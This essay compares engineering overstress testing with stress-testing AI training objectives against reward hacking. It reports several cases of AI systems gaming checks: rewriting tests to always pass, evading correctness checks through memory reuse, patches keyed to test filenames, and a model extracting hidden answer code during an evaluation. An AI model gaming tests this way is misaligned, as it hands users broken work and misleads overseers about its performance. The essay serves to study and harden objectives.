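# Overstress and accelerated life testing as a model for testing AI objectives

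## The comparison between testing a part and testing an objective

Overstress testing means loading a product harder than its users will, to learn how it will behave in use. A crane maker hangs more than the rated weight from a new hook before selling it. An electronics firm heats and shakes a circuit board until something fails, then redesigns whatever failed. Accelerated life testing also estimates how long a product will last. For example, engineers run samples of cable insulation at raised voltage for some weeks, and calculate from the failures how many years the insulation will last at normal voltage.

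Engineers use accelerated tests because they don't have time to test parts for their full service life. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose design and construction may leave only eight months for testing components that must then work for 10 or 15 years. Engineers therefore raise the temperature, the voltage or the rate of use and extrapolate from the results. They have done this for many decades and know a good deal about when the extrapolation goes wrong.

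Developers of AI systems face a problem that looks similar. They train a system to maximize a score, and they want to know whether a high score will still mean good work when much stronger systems are trying to maximize it. Before they can tell whether the engineers' methods fit this problem, they need to identify what corresponds to the hook and what corresponds to the weight.

### Objectives, intended goals and exploits

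An objective is the reward function, score or written goal that developers train or tell an AI system to maximize. In reinforcement learning, where a system tries things and a numerical reward strengthens whatever scored well, the objective is that reward. For a system that writes software, it is often a suite of tests, with a reward of 1 for code that passes and 0 for code that fails. The objective only approximates the intended goal, which is what the designers wanted. In this case they want working software, and tests are an easy way to recognize it.

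An exploit is a way to score highly on the objective while failing the intended goal. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small research environment, has about the cleanest version of the idea. A model gets an arithmetic puzzle and two files, one for its solution and one containing the test. The objective, $R_{\text{proxy}}$, is 1 if the test returns True. The intended goal, $R_{\text{true}}$, is a correct solution, which the researchers can check exactly because the puzzle is only arithmetic. An exploit is any attempt with $R_{\text{proxy}} = 1$ and $R_{\text{true}} = 0$. There are two obvious ones: change the numbers in the solution file until a trivial expression fits them, or rewrite the test so that it always returns True. (Research papers mostly say "proxy reward" for the objective, "true" or "gold" reward for the intended goal, and "reward hacking" for finding exploits.)

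Exploits also appear where nobody planted them. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI presented an "AI CUDA Engineer", which combined a language model with evolutionary search to write faster programs for graphics processors, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside analysts could not verify the speed-ups. The company then conceded, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and in some cases had avoided the correctness check. Stanford's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a public set of graphics-processor programming tasks, describes a similar trick. The submitted program computes nothing but passes because the checker reads the output from the same region of memory that the reference program uses, and finds the right answer there. Because a program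 that does nothing is also very fast, it scores well on an objective of "correct and quick".

### Optimizers, and three ways to press harder

An optimizer is anything that searches for high scores. It can be a simple procedure that generates a hundred drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one, a training run, or a capable agent told to make the tests pass. Optimization pressure is how hard the optimizer searches, and there are three common ways to increase it.

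The easiest way to increase the stress on an objective is to draw more samples from the same model and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose one output in a thousand is an exploit that outscores every honest answer. An exploit is then selected whenever at least one appears among the $n$ samples. The probability of this is $1 - 0.999^n$, which is about 63% for a thousand samples and over 99% for five thousand. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested learned reward models this way with up to 60,000 samples and found that the quality of the chosen answers first improved and then declined. Letting one agent work for longer can have a similar effect. In *SpecBench* (2026), the gap between coding agents' scores and their real performance widened as their budget of steps grew.

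Training longer changes the model itself. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which features of the request mattered. One of their objectives measured only whether the features the model cited were sufficient to determine the decision. Citing more features can never make a set less sufficient, so the model drifted towards citing everything. One late explanation listed eight features when only three determined the decision. After 150 training steps, the score on the objective was 0.940, but the exact measure of quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact measure for the same number of steps raised it to 0.871. The flawed objective produced a worse model than the exact measure in all ten replication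 runs, although the size of the loss varied more than the researchers could explain.

The remaining way is to use a more capable agent. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) gave two models of different strength the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests that decide whether a fix passes. Rajan asked each model for patches that would pass without solving the problem, ran them, and compared their behaviour with that of the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 got a deviating patch past the tests on 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same prompt, did so on 57.8% on average. Some of these deviations may be harmless, but the figures are 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes. Repeated runs also increased the number of tasks on which the stronger model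 succeeded, from 28 or 29 in each run to 35 across three runs.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable agents put more stress on an objective. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found, in reinforcement-learning environments, that larger models earned more on the objective and less on the true reward, which sometimes dropped suddenly. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger went no further wrong than the smaller when both had moved the same distance from their starting points. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, which also solved 88.5% of the tasks, to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Part of the explanation is probably that a model can find an exploit without using it. Rajan ordered his models to cheat, so his numbers measure what they can find. Without such an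 order, a strong model may see a loophole and leave it alone, or never look for one.

### What corresponds to what

In this comparison, the objective is the specimen and the AI system pursuing it is the load, because the question is whether the objective holds up. It is easy to mistake the AI system for the specimen, since the worry is about AI systems. Replacing the system with a stronger one corresponds to testing the same specimen under a heavier load.

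The specimen also includes the scorer and the environment. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, divide an agent's task environment into the written instruction, the workspace in which the agent runs, the program that assigns the reward, and the list of files that pass from the workspace to that program. They call the environment hackable if an agent can reach the target reward without satisfying the instruction. In one experiment, they moved the grading program for 102 tasks into a separate, sealed-off workspace and left the instructions unchanged. The success rate of Claude Opus 5's attempts to cheat fell from 69.9% to 30.1%. Two specimens with the same written goal can differ that much in strength, so a test result applies to the objective together with its scorer and environment.

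| Notion | Engineering part | AI objective |
|---|---|---|
| Specimen | A hook, a beam, a circuit board | The objective with its scorer and environment |
| Load | Weight, heat, voltage, vibration | The optimizer, at some optimization pressure |
| Use condition | The loads and surroundings of normal service | The optimizers that will pursue the objective, including future ones |
| Failure | The part breaks, wears out or stops working | The optimizer lands on an exploit |
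| Margin | The gap between the greatest expected load and the load that breaks the part | The gap between the strongest expected optimizer and the weakest one that lands on an exploit |

Two rows of the table are weaker than they look. One is failure. A broken hook is obvious, but an exploit is recorded as a success, and telling it from a real success takes a second, independent measurement. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier AI models, had this problem when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and METR detected such cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same agent set-up. METR's usual method counts cheating attempts as failures,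 which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement.

It is also not always obvious what counts as a failure. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a comparison of coding models on twenty tasks, reports a suspicious pattern across the models on one task but concludes that it is better interpreted as ordinary engineering.

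Margin is the other shaky row, because a margin needs a unit. Ten tonnes is ten tonnes whether a crane or a truck applies it. For optimization pressure the usual candidate is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another: here, how far the optimizer has shifted the system's outputs from those of its starting version. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat it as a budget $K$, and write the optimizer's task as

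$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \le K,$$

where $\hat r$ is the score on the objective, $\pi_0$ the starting system and $\pi$ the optimized one. For keeping the best of $n$ samples the divergence has a simple formula, $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, so a thousand samples amount to about 6 units and 60,000 samples to about 10.

Divergence works well as a measure of how hard a system is pressing on an objective within one method, but not across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than sampling for the same effect on the score, and they advise against using divergence to compare optimization algorithms. A system can also drift a long way in directions unrelated to the objective, or make a tiny, well-aimed change that matters a great deal. A finding that an objective holds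 up to 10 units therefore applies only to the method tested, and a safety factor worked out for sampling may not apply to reinforcement learning.

### A service life that has not happened yet

A beam weakens over twenty years of rain and vibration, and the engineer has to test it before those years have passed. An objective such as a test suite stays the same unless somebody edits it, but the systems trying to pass it change. The 49 tasks in Rajan's audit did not get weaker between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5.5, but someone who had tested them only with Sonnet 4 would have thought them much sounder than they were. Rajan therefore wants every such rate to be reported with the name of the attacker.

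The general practical problem is that the optimizer an objective will one day face may not exist yet. Zeng and colleagues say they aim to use present models to prepare environments for more capable future agents.

Some developers respond by limiting how far ahead they look. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan to prepare for capabilities that could plausibly arrive over the next several scales of development. The plan defers anything beyond them, on the assumption that progress will come without large sudden jumps. This resembles an operating envelope, the range of conditions that a product is designed to meet. There is also a theoretical argument that objectives need one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes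 an imperfect objective brings about catastrophe, unless the objective carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. In the same model, an agent of limited ability can improve things even with an imperfect objective. If real systems resemble the model, whether an objective is safe depends on how capable the agent is, just as whether a rope is strong enough depends on the load.

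Engineers have four ways of reasoning from an overstress test to service:

- Proof load: the item survived a load above its working load, so it should carry the working load.
- Safety factor: the structure can bear several times the greatest load that anyone expects, so moderate errors in the estimates will not bring it down.
- Highly accelerated life test (HALT): raise the stress in steps until the product fails, then repair the weak point. This gives no lifetime, and Escobar and Meeker warn that predicting normal use from such data is very risky.
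- Accelerated life test (ALT): record failure times at raised stress and convert them, through a model of how stress speeds up the failure, into lifetimes at the use condition.

In each of these, the engineer can produce conditions harsher than those in service. The reverse seems to hold for an objective, because the strongest optimizer available to a tester today may be much weaker than those later applied to the objective, and the tester can't use a model that nobody has built.

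The comparison may also fail because the two kinds of load act differently. A weight hanging from a chain pulls equally on every link, and the weak link breaks first only because it is weak. A shake table likewise runs whatever vibration its operator chose beforehand, wherever the bad solder joint is. An optimizer concentrates its effort on the weak point. In the sampling example above, exploits made up a thousandth of the possible outputs but were the selected output about 63% of the time. The patches in Rajan's audit show how narrow these weak points can be. One, for the web framework Django, sets certain security variables only for the literal file names that appear in the test. Another, for the astronomy library Astropy, changes its behaviour only when one of two particular test functions has called it.

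## Proof loads and safety factors

Steel can contain cracks too small to see, but a new crane hook that survives a proof test at one and a half times its rated weight has no crack large enough to have broken it under that load. Engineers overloaded new parts long before they could say how large such a crack would be. According to *Significant Issues in Proof Testing*, a review for NASA (Chell, McClung and colleagues, 1994), a successful proof test had no quantitative interpretation until 1959, when engineers first applied fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks spread, to the results.

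### How a proof load limits the size of a crack

Stress is force per unit of area, and a crack concentrates it at the crack's tip. In a brittle material, a crack runs through the part when

$$Y\sigma\sqrt{\pi a} = K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the stress in megapascals (MPa), $a$ the size of the crack, $Y$ a number that depends on the shape of the part and the crack, and $K$ the toughness, which engineers measure for each material. Solving for $a$ gives the smallest crack that breaks the part at a given stress:

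$$a = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{K}{Y\sigma}\right)^2.$$

For example, a steel part with $K = 30$ MPa√m and $Y = 1$ has a critical crack size of about 3.2 mm at a proof stress of 300 MPa, so any crack in a part that survives the test is smaller than that. At a working stress of 200 MPa the critical size is about 7.2 mm, so a surviving crack must grow to at least 2.25 times its size before normal use can break the part. This factor is $(300/200)^2$, because the critical size is inversely proportional to the square of the stress. A 50% overload therefore excludes more than half of the range of crack sizes that would not break the part in normal use.

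Engineers can convert this gap into a period of safe use. AFGROW's *Description of the Proof Test Method*, part of a handbook for aircraft designers, credits the method to Tiffany and Masters in 1965. If cracks in this part never grow faster than a thousandth of a millimetre per flight, the largest crack that could have survived the test would take at least about 4,000 flights to grow from 3.2 to 7.2 mm. Conversely, an operator who needs 5,000 flights must rule out starting cracks larger than about 2.2 mm, which takes a proof stress of about 364 MPa.

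A tougher part is better in service, but a proof test is less informative about it because larger cracks survive the test. If $K$ was actually 33 and not 30, the largest crack that could survive rises from 3.2 to about 3.9 mm. The military specification that the handbook quotes therefore tells designers to assume the highest plausible toughness when they interpret a proof test.

Some steels lose toughness in the cold, so a proof test at low temperature can rule out smaller cracks. If cooling lowered $K$ to 24 in the example, the same 300 MPa would exclude every crack above about 2 mm. AFGROW's *Demonstration of Initial Flaw Sizes Smaller Than Those Specified* describes US Air Force proof tests of the F-111 strike aircraft at −40 degrees, which loaded the steel structure that carries the load between its wings. There was reason to worry about hidden flaws, since one F-111 failed after 105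 hours of flight because a forging flaw had grown into a fatigue crack (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010, *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety*).

The method works less well for ductile metals, which stretch and tear before they break. Parts with large cracks survive the overload, so Chell and colleagues suggest that a cheap inspection may be more effective than a proof test. But they also report that Rocketdyne, a rocket engine maker, loaded ductile parts several times and found that the surviving parts lasted better in service.

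A proof test is informative because an established law connects the load to the size of a hidden flaw. Engineers obtained the law from other experiments, and it must hold for the material being tested.

### Limit load, ultimate load and the factor of 1.5

A proof test checks an individual item before it goes into use, whereas a safety factor applies to a whole design. The US rules for transport aircraft, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), define limit loads as the greatest loads expected in service. Ultimate loads are limit loads multiplied by a safety factor, which is 1.5 unless the rules specify another. The structure must carry limit loads without harmful permanent bending, and ultimate loads for at least three seconds without failing. The *Factor of safety* section had the same wording in February 2026.

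The factor of 1.5 came out of decades of practice. In the 1920s and early 1930s, engineers designed aircraft for three flight attitudes and spread the loads over the wing without considering aerodynamics (Modlin and Zipay, 2014, *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*). Various spacecraft have used a factor of 1.4. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, explains the origin and proper interpretation of both factors.

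Manufacturers show that a wing meets the safety factor by bending one on the ground, sometimes until it breaks. In 1995 the wings of a Boeing 777 broke at 154% of the greatest expected load (the limit load), according to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. In February 2006 an Airbus A380 wing ruptured between the two engines at 1.45 times the limit load, 3.3% short of the target, according to Associated Press' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006). AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) adds that the computer model of the wing had predicted the breaking load to within 3%, and that earlier work to save weight may have left no room for error in the test. According to FlightGlobal, the co-chief executive of Airbus's majority shareholder said that the company would not repeat the test and that the wing might need minor local reinforcement.

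The A380 wing that failed the test still carried 45% more than the highest load expected in flight. Both wings broke within about 4% of the required load, one above it and one below, as one would expect if designers remove weight until a wing only just meets the requirement. Designers who do this preserve the margin deliberately, and they can only do so if they can calculate quite accurately where the wing will break.

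A test to destruction also checks the engineers' model of the structure. Boeing tested a wing box for the 787, the main load-bearing part of the wing, by raising the load in steps of 10% to 130% of limit load and then steadily until the box failed somewhere beyond 150%. Boeing did not disclose the breaking load, but a vice-president told FlightGlobal that the wing broke where engineers had expected. If it had broken somewhere else at the same load, it would still have passed, but the engineers would have learned that their model was wrong. In March 2010 Boeing bent the wings of a complete 787 test airframe upward by about 25 feet at 150% of the most extreme expected forces (Boeing 2010).

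### What the factor covers and what it leaves out

The factor of 1.5 protects against moderate errors in a calculation about one heavy load. A gust may be somewhat stronger than the designers assumed, or the stress at a joint may be somewhat higher than the computer model predicted.

Engineers deal with many other uncertainties separately. The 2010 rules require a manufacturer to correct test results for variation in the material, except where several elements share the load. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* requires well-defined service environments and limit loads, and standard manufacturing controls. It doesn't cover determining the loads, fracture control, or any extra factors for uncertainty about the loads. Engineers therefore have to determine the greatest expected load separately before they apply NASA's factors.

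The safety factor doesn't cover wear either. A wing that holds 150% of limit load for three seconds may still crack after twenty years of ordinary flights, so manufacturers run a separate fatigue test that applies service loads repeatedly. Boeing's fatigue test of the 787 took five years and simulated more than 160,000 flights, about 3.6 times the design life of 44,000, as Aerospace Testing International reported in 2015. Boeing's *777 Quality Information* gives 120,000 simulated flights for the 777, or three design lifetimes. The most-flown 777 has made about 43,000 flights, more than one design lifetime but only about a third of the number simulated in the test.

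Fatigue margins are measured in numbers of flights and the static margin in load, so engineers can't convert one into the other. A wing with a static safety factor of 2 could have a shorter fatigue life than a wing with a factor of 1.5.

Some dangers fall outside both kinds of margin. Tiffany and colleagues describe accidents that began with faulty maintenance, corrosion, bird strikes and pieces of a broken engine. In one, an Aloha Airlines 737 lost part of its fuselage after many small cracks developed along its joints. A stronger wing would have helped in few of these cases. Designers deal with these dangers in other ways, such as giving a structure several load paths so that the aircraft can survive if one part breaks.

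### Four premises, applied to objectives

Engineers who reason from a proof load or a safety factor rely on these premises:

- Loads lie on one scale, so that it makes sense to call one load greater than another.
- An item that survives a higher load would survive a lower one.
- The engineer knows the greatest load that the item will meet in service.
- The test leaves the specimen sound.

Even for aircraft, safety margins share one scale only within a single kind of load. Airworthiness rules require manufacturers to show compliance for each critical loading condition, because a wing that resists upward bending may be weak in twisting. Developers who wanted to rate an objective would likewise need a separate figure for each kind of optimizer, since divergence is not comparable between them. A list of margins is less convenient than a single figure, but aircraft engineers already use such lists.

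**The greatest service load.** Aircraft makers can measure gusts and landings. The 2010 rules require them to check their methods for calculating loads against flight measurements, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. The measurements remain useful because the weather of the next decade will be roughly like that of the last. Developers have no such record for future models, so this premise is the weakest of the four when applied to an AI objective. Raising the safety factor does little when the load it multiplies is unknown.

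A proof load can damage the part it tests. Chell and colleagues list crack growth during the test, harmful residual stresses and loss of ductility, and they cite earlier cases of components that failed after an overload had apparently weakened them. A proof load can also lengthen a part's life. Dawicke, Poe and colleagues tested flat panels with cracks like those in airliner fuselages and found that panels lasted longer after a proof load, because the overload slowed the growth of the cracks. Tests on proof-loaded panels can therefore overestimate the life of panels that were never overloaded. The Comet airliner's fatigue test was misleading for this reason.

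A proof test should leave the tested item undamaged, which is easier to achieve with an AI objective than with hardware. A test suite is a set of files, so running agents against it repeatedly doesn't wear it out. But if an agent rewrote the test, as was possible in Countdown-Code, and nobody restored the file, the next agent would face an objective that accepts anything. Developers can avoid this by starting every run from a clean copy, which isn't possible with a physical part such as a crane hook.

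A piece of metal that survives a single pull will almost certainly survive a weaker one, but this may not hold when the load repeats. In a 1962 fatigue test of an aircraft's wing, the US Air Force raised the load to 90% of the limit load every 200 simulated flights to mark the crack surfaces for later study. The National Academies' *Aging of U.S. Air Force Aircraft* (1997) reports that these peaks slowed the cracks and artificially prolonged the wing's life in the test. When the Air Force repeated the test without the peaks in 1972, the wing cracked more and failed completely at 43,200 simulated flight hours.

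### Why a pass by a strong agent does not cover a weak one

Even on its first run, an objective can pass with a strong agent though it would fail with a weaker one. Suppose three agents attempt a coding task whose tests have a loophole. The weak agent can neither solve the task nor find the loophole, so it fails without cheating. The middling agent can't solve the task either, but it finds the loophole and passes by cheating. The strong agent solves the task. A tester who tries only the strong agent sees a correct solution and concludes that the objective is sound. The objective then fails when it is used with the middling agent.

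It helps to give the two abilities separate thresholds. Let $c$ be the strength of the agent, $h$ the strength needed to solve the task honestly, and $e$ the strength needed to find the exploit. Assume that an agent which can solve the task does so. The objective then fails when

$$e \le c < h.$$

A hook fails at every load above its strength, whereas this objective fails only within a band of loads and holds above and below it. Passing a test above the band gives evidence about $h$ but leaves $e$ unknown.

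With many tasks, the share on which an agent cheats rises and then falls as the agent gets stronger. Suppose an objective covers ten tasks that take strengths of 1 to 10 to solve honestly, and each has a loophole that takes a strength of 3 to find. An agent that cheats only when it can't solve a task honestly will solve two tasks at strength 2 and never cheat. At strength 3 it solves three tasks and cheats on the other seven. At strength 6 it cheats on four, and at strength 10 on none. So a test at strength 10 finds no cheating, even though the objective fails on 70% of its tasks at strength 3.

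The example assumes that an able agent prefers honest work, and published measurements give this some support. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, the model that never cheated also solved most of the tasks, much like the strong agent in the example. However, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, also a strong model, cheated unusually often. The two findings are compatible if cheating depends on how hard the task is for the particular agent. Time-horizon evaluations like METR's deliberately include tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where even a very strong model is in the position of the example's middling agent. This is only a possible explanation, because the two evaluations also differ in their models, tools and definitions of cheating. A direct test would give the same tasks to models of varying ability and count honest solutions and exploits separately.

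Rajan's models were instructed to cheat, so his rates depend only on $e$, and the simple load analogy came closer to holding in his tests.

The same hump can appear with one unchanging model, if the optimizer draws samples and keeps the best. When an exploit outscores every honest answer, the chance of selecting one only rises with the number of samples, and a test with many samples does cover use with fewer. But many exploits score below a perfect honest answer. Let $p$ be the probability that a sample is an exploit and $q$ the probability that it is a perfect honest answer, which scores higher, and let everything else score lower than the exploit. The optimizer lands on an exploit when the $n$ samples contain at least one exploit and no perfect answer:

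$$P(n) = (1-q)^n - (1-p-q)^n.$$

With exploits at one in a hundred and perfect answers at one in a thousand, the results are:

| Samples drawn | Chance that the selected answer is an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 240 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

A tester who drew 5,000 samples would almost certainly get a perfect answer and approve the objective, but a user who drew 240 to save money would get an exploit nearly three times out of four.

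The remedy is to test an objective across the whole range of optimizers that might pursue it, including weak ones. Testers can at least cover the weak end of that range, because weaker models and smaller samples already exist.

### Can a test limit the exploits that remain?

Passing a proof load sets an upper limit on the size of any cracks in a part. Sampling can set a similar limit on how often a model produces exploits. Suppose a tester draws 60,000 samples from a model, checks each one with an independent measure, and finds no exploits. If exploits made up one output in 20,000, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that exploits are rarer than that.

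If a user keeps the best of 1,000 samples from the same model, and the exploit rate is just under the limit, the chance that at least one sample contains an exploit is still almost 5%. For 10,000 samples it is about 39%. The user might not select an exploit even if one appears, but the test does not rule out that they will.

The sampling test gives a weaker guarantee than the proof test of the cracked steel part. The steel part's proof load was only 1.5 times the working load, yet its maker could promise that the part would not break until a crack had grown for thousands of flights. The sampling test was sixty times as severe as the use, and a risk of up to 5% remains. This is because metal has a sharp threshold, so a crack below the critical size has no effect under a single load, whereas a rare exploit has no such threshold and can turn up in any sample, however few the user draws.

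The limit also applies only to the model that produced the samples. A different model, or the same one after more training, may produce exploits a thousand times as often. Engineers can use the equation for $K$ to relate one load on steel to another, but nobody has a comparably reliable equation relating the exploits one model finds to those a stronger one will find.

### What unit would a safety factor for an objective have?

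A safety factor is useful because it doesn't depend on the choice of unit. A wing that breaks at 1.5 times its limit load does so whether the load is measured in newtons or pounds. For optimization pressure, the factor depends on how the pressure is measured. If an objective holds up to 60,000 samples and its users will draw at most 1,000, the factor is 60. Measured by divergence, the same two loads are about 10 and 5.9 units, so the factor is 1.7. Both factors are correct, but an engineer who required a factor of at least 2 would accept the objective on the first scale and reject it on the second.

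Effective compute is the closest thing in practice to an agreed unit for safety margins. It is roughly the computation that would have been needed to train a model of the same ability without any improvement in training methods, so it counts better techniques as well as more hardware. Several AI developers used it to set margins in their safety policies. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required a test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also aimed for a safety buffer, so that tests would give a warning when a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the capabilities that worried the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which means further training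 of a finished model. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Developers have since revised these policies, so the numbers illustrate how a margin can be written and may not be current requirements.

These buffers resemble the crack calculation more than the wing test. A model that has just missed the warning level can grow at most fourfold before the next test, and the dangerous level is sixfold away, so the next test comes before the model reaches it. Aircraft operators set inspection intervals in the same way, using the rate at which a crack grows to schedule the next inspection before it reaches the critical size. But the buffers in the policies allow for growth in a model's capability, and were not designed to measure how much pressure an objective can take.

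One could adapt the unit to that purpose. A developer would let the strongest available model attack an objective, and approve the objective only for systems trained with, say, a quarter of that model's effective compute. This gives a safety factor of 4 without requiring a model that doesn't exist yet. The tester would have to order the model to cheat, as Rajan did, because otherwise it might solve the tasks honestly and leave the loopholes undiscovered. However, the developer could not use the objective to train the strongest model itself, which is usually the one developers most want to train.

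Effective compute measures only part of the load, because it describes how a model was trained, and pressure also depends on how people use it. Rajan's repeated runs and SpecBench's larger step budgets both raised the pressure without additional training. An objective approved with a safety factor of 4 in effective compute could lose that margin if someone ran a smaller model for longer, and there is no published conversion rate for calculating how much longer that would take.

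## Highly accelerated tests that break the product to find weak points

In a highly accelerated life test (HALT), engineers raise the stress until the product fails, study the failure, change the design and start again. HALT has no passing load, unlike a proof test, in which a part passes if it survives a load the engineer chose beforehand. Gregg Hobbs, who coined the name HALT in 1988, calls this discovery testing in *HALT and HASS The Accepted Quality and Reliability Paradigm* (2008). He contrasts it with compliance testing, in which a company hopes to see no failures so that it can begin production. Hobbs sold seminars and consulting on the method, so his success stories need some discounting.

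### How a HALT runs

The usual specimen is an electronic assembly such as a circuit board, and a handful of prototypes is enough. Electronics360, a trade publication, gives a typical sequence:

1. Cool the board in steps of 10 °C, for example from 0 °C down to −100 °C, until it fails.
2. Heat it in steps, for example from 25 °C up to 150 °C, until it fails.
3. Swing it between hot and cold at more than 60 °C per minute.
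4. Shake it in all directions at once, in steps up to about 50 g (multiples of the acceleration of gravity).
5. Apply the temperature swings and the vibration together.

After each step, the engineers hold the stress steady and check whether the board still works. Two industry standards specify a hold of at least ten minutes, according to CALCE's *Explanation of the Stress Tests*, a guide from a reliability group at the University of Maryland. For each kind of stress, the engineers record an operating limit, at which the board stops working properly but recovers when the stress falls, and a destruct limit, at which it stays broken. They use these limits to plan the last stage, in which the temperature typically swings to within 5 or 10 °C of the operating limits while the vibration climbs from 5 or 10 g. This stage comes last because it is the most severe, and it is meant to catch defects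 that the earlier stages missed.

A damaged board can still pass a test. CALCE warns that the failures engineers detect depend on how much of the board's function they check. Hobbs describes an experiment on 13 samples with cracked solder joints. Each sample malfunctioned only at its own combination of temperature and vibration, so all of them would have passed a check done without those stresses.

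The engineers then look for the root cause. If a wire has snapped at a nick, replacing the wire repairs only that board. The engineers have to find where in production the nick arose, change the tool that made it, and repeat the conditions that broke the wire to see whether the change worked. Hobbs complains that many companies only fix the broken units, which costs nearly as much as the full process and gains little.

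In one of his cases, a maker of farm equipment put a new product through its normal 125-hour test. The product failed about three quarters of the way through, so the company fixed the fault and started again. The same thing happened twice more, with a different fault each time. The company then ran a HALT on an original, unrepaired model and within hours found all three faults and a fourth. With all four repaired, the product completed the 125-hour test twice.

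Overstress works this quickly because damage concentrates at flaws. In metal fatigue, the damage $D$ after $n$ cycles at stress $\sigma$ is roughly

$$D \approx n\,\sigma^{\beta},$$

where Hobbs puts $\beta$ between 8 and 12 for most materials when failure takes many cycles. A void in a solder joint might double the stress around it. With $\beta = 10$, damage there builds up $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as fast as in a sound joint. When the flawed joint breaks, the sound ones have used up only a thousandth of their lives.

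### A list of weaknesses and no lifetime

Escobar and Meeker complain that engineers use the term "accelerated test" for two completely different things. In a quantitative test, engineers generally know the failure mechanism in advance and know something about how stress speeds it up, so they can calculate a lifetime in normal use. A highly accelerated life test (HALT) is qualitative. It is meant to reveal weaknesses that nobody had listed, and it produces a record of what broke, at what stress and why.

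A lifetime calculated from a highly accelerated test can be too uncertain for planning maintenance. In a 1991 demonstration, Hobbs exposed a fault in a piece of aircraft equipment after ten minutes of vibration at four times the specified level. If stress in the part rises in proportion to the vibration, his formula converts those ten minutes into $10 \times 4^{\beta}$ minutes at the specified level. That is about 15 months of continuous shaking for $\beta = 8$ and 319 years for $\beta = 12$.

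A better estimate of $\beta$ would narrow the range, but engineers repair the faults that a HALT exposes, so the failure times describe a design that nobody will sell. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list predicting life from a HALT among the common pitfalls of accelerated testing.

### Two ways to misread a HALT

Extreme stress can break a product in ways that normal use never would. Escobar and Meeker report a case from Wayne Nelson's 1990 textbook on accelerated testing, in which a costly effort went into removing a failure that would never have occurred in actual use. They therefore want engineers to decide whether each failure could happen in service before spending money to fix it.

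Sources disagree about how often HALT produces failures that would not occur in normal use. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US defence equipment, HALT concentrates on failures that are unlikely under normal conditions. Hobbs holds that most HALT failures are real. In one of his examples, a HALT on four units found 97% of the problems that later appeared when 12 units ran day and night for 16 weeks under normal conditions. The designers had refused to act on the HALT results until the slower test confirmed them. However, the 97% excludes any failures that appeared only in the HALT, which is the kind Nelson's company wasted its money on.

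The opposite mistake is to read too much into survival. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, heavily promoted HALT for finding weaknesses. But *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (2015), a Sandia report, criticizes testing a few units at a single very high stress, seeing no failures, and claiming that the product has reached a certain reliability. Supporting that claim requires knowing how the probability of failure changes with stress.

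Much of the claim can come from that assumption. Suppose five units all survive a test at twice the normal stress. If each unit had only a 55% chance of surviving, all five would still survive about one time in twenty, so at 95% confidence the test supports a reliability of just 55% at that stress. An engineer who assumes that the probability of failure is proportional to the tenth power of stress can divide the remaining 45% by 1,024 and claim a reliability of 99.96% in normal use. From the same test, an engineer who assumes the second power divides by 4 and gets 89%.

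### The same loop on an objective

To run a highly accelerated life test (HALT) on an objective, testers let a strong optimizer search for high scores, separate the exploits from the honest successes, repair the objective and search again. Rajan's audit covers the first half of this loop. It compares each patch with the reference fix, much as a hardware tester would check all of a circuit board's functions. Zeng and colleagues went on to repair the objective by sealing off the grading program, which more than halved Claude Opus 5's success at cheating.

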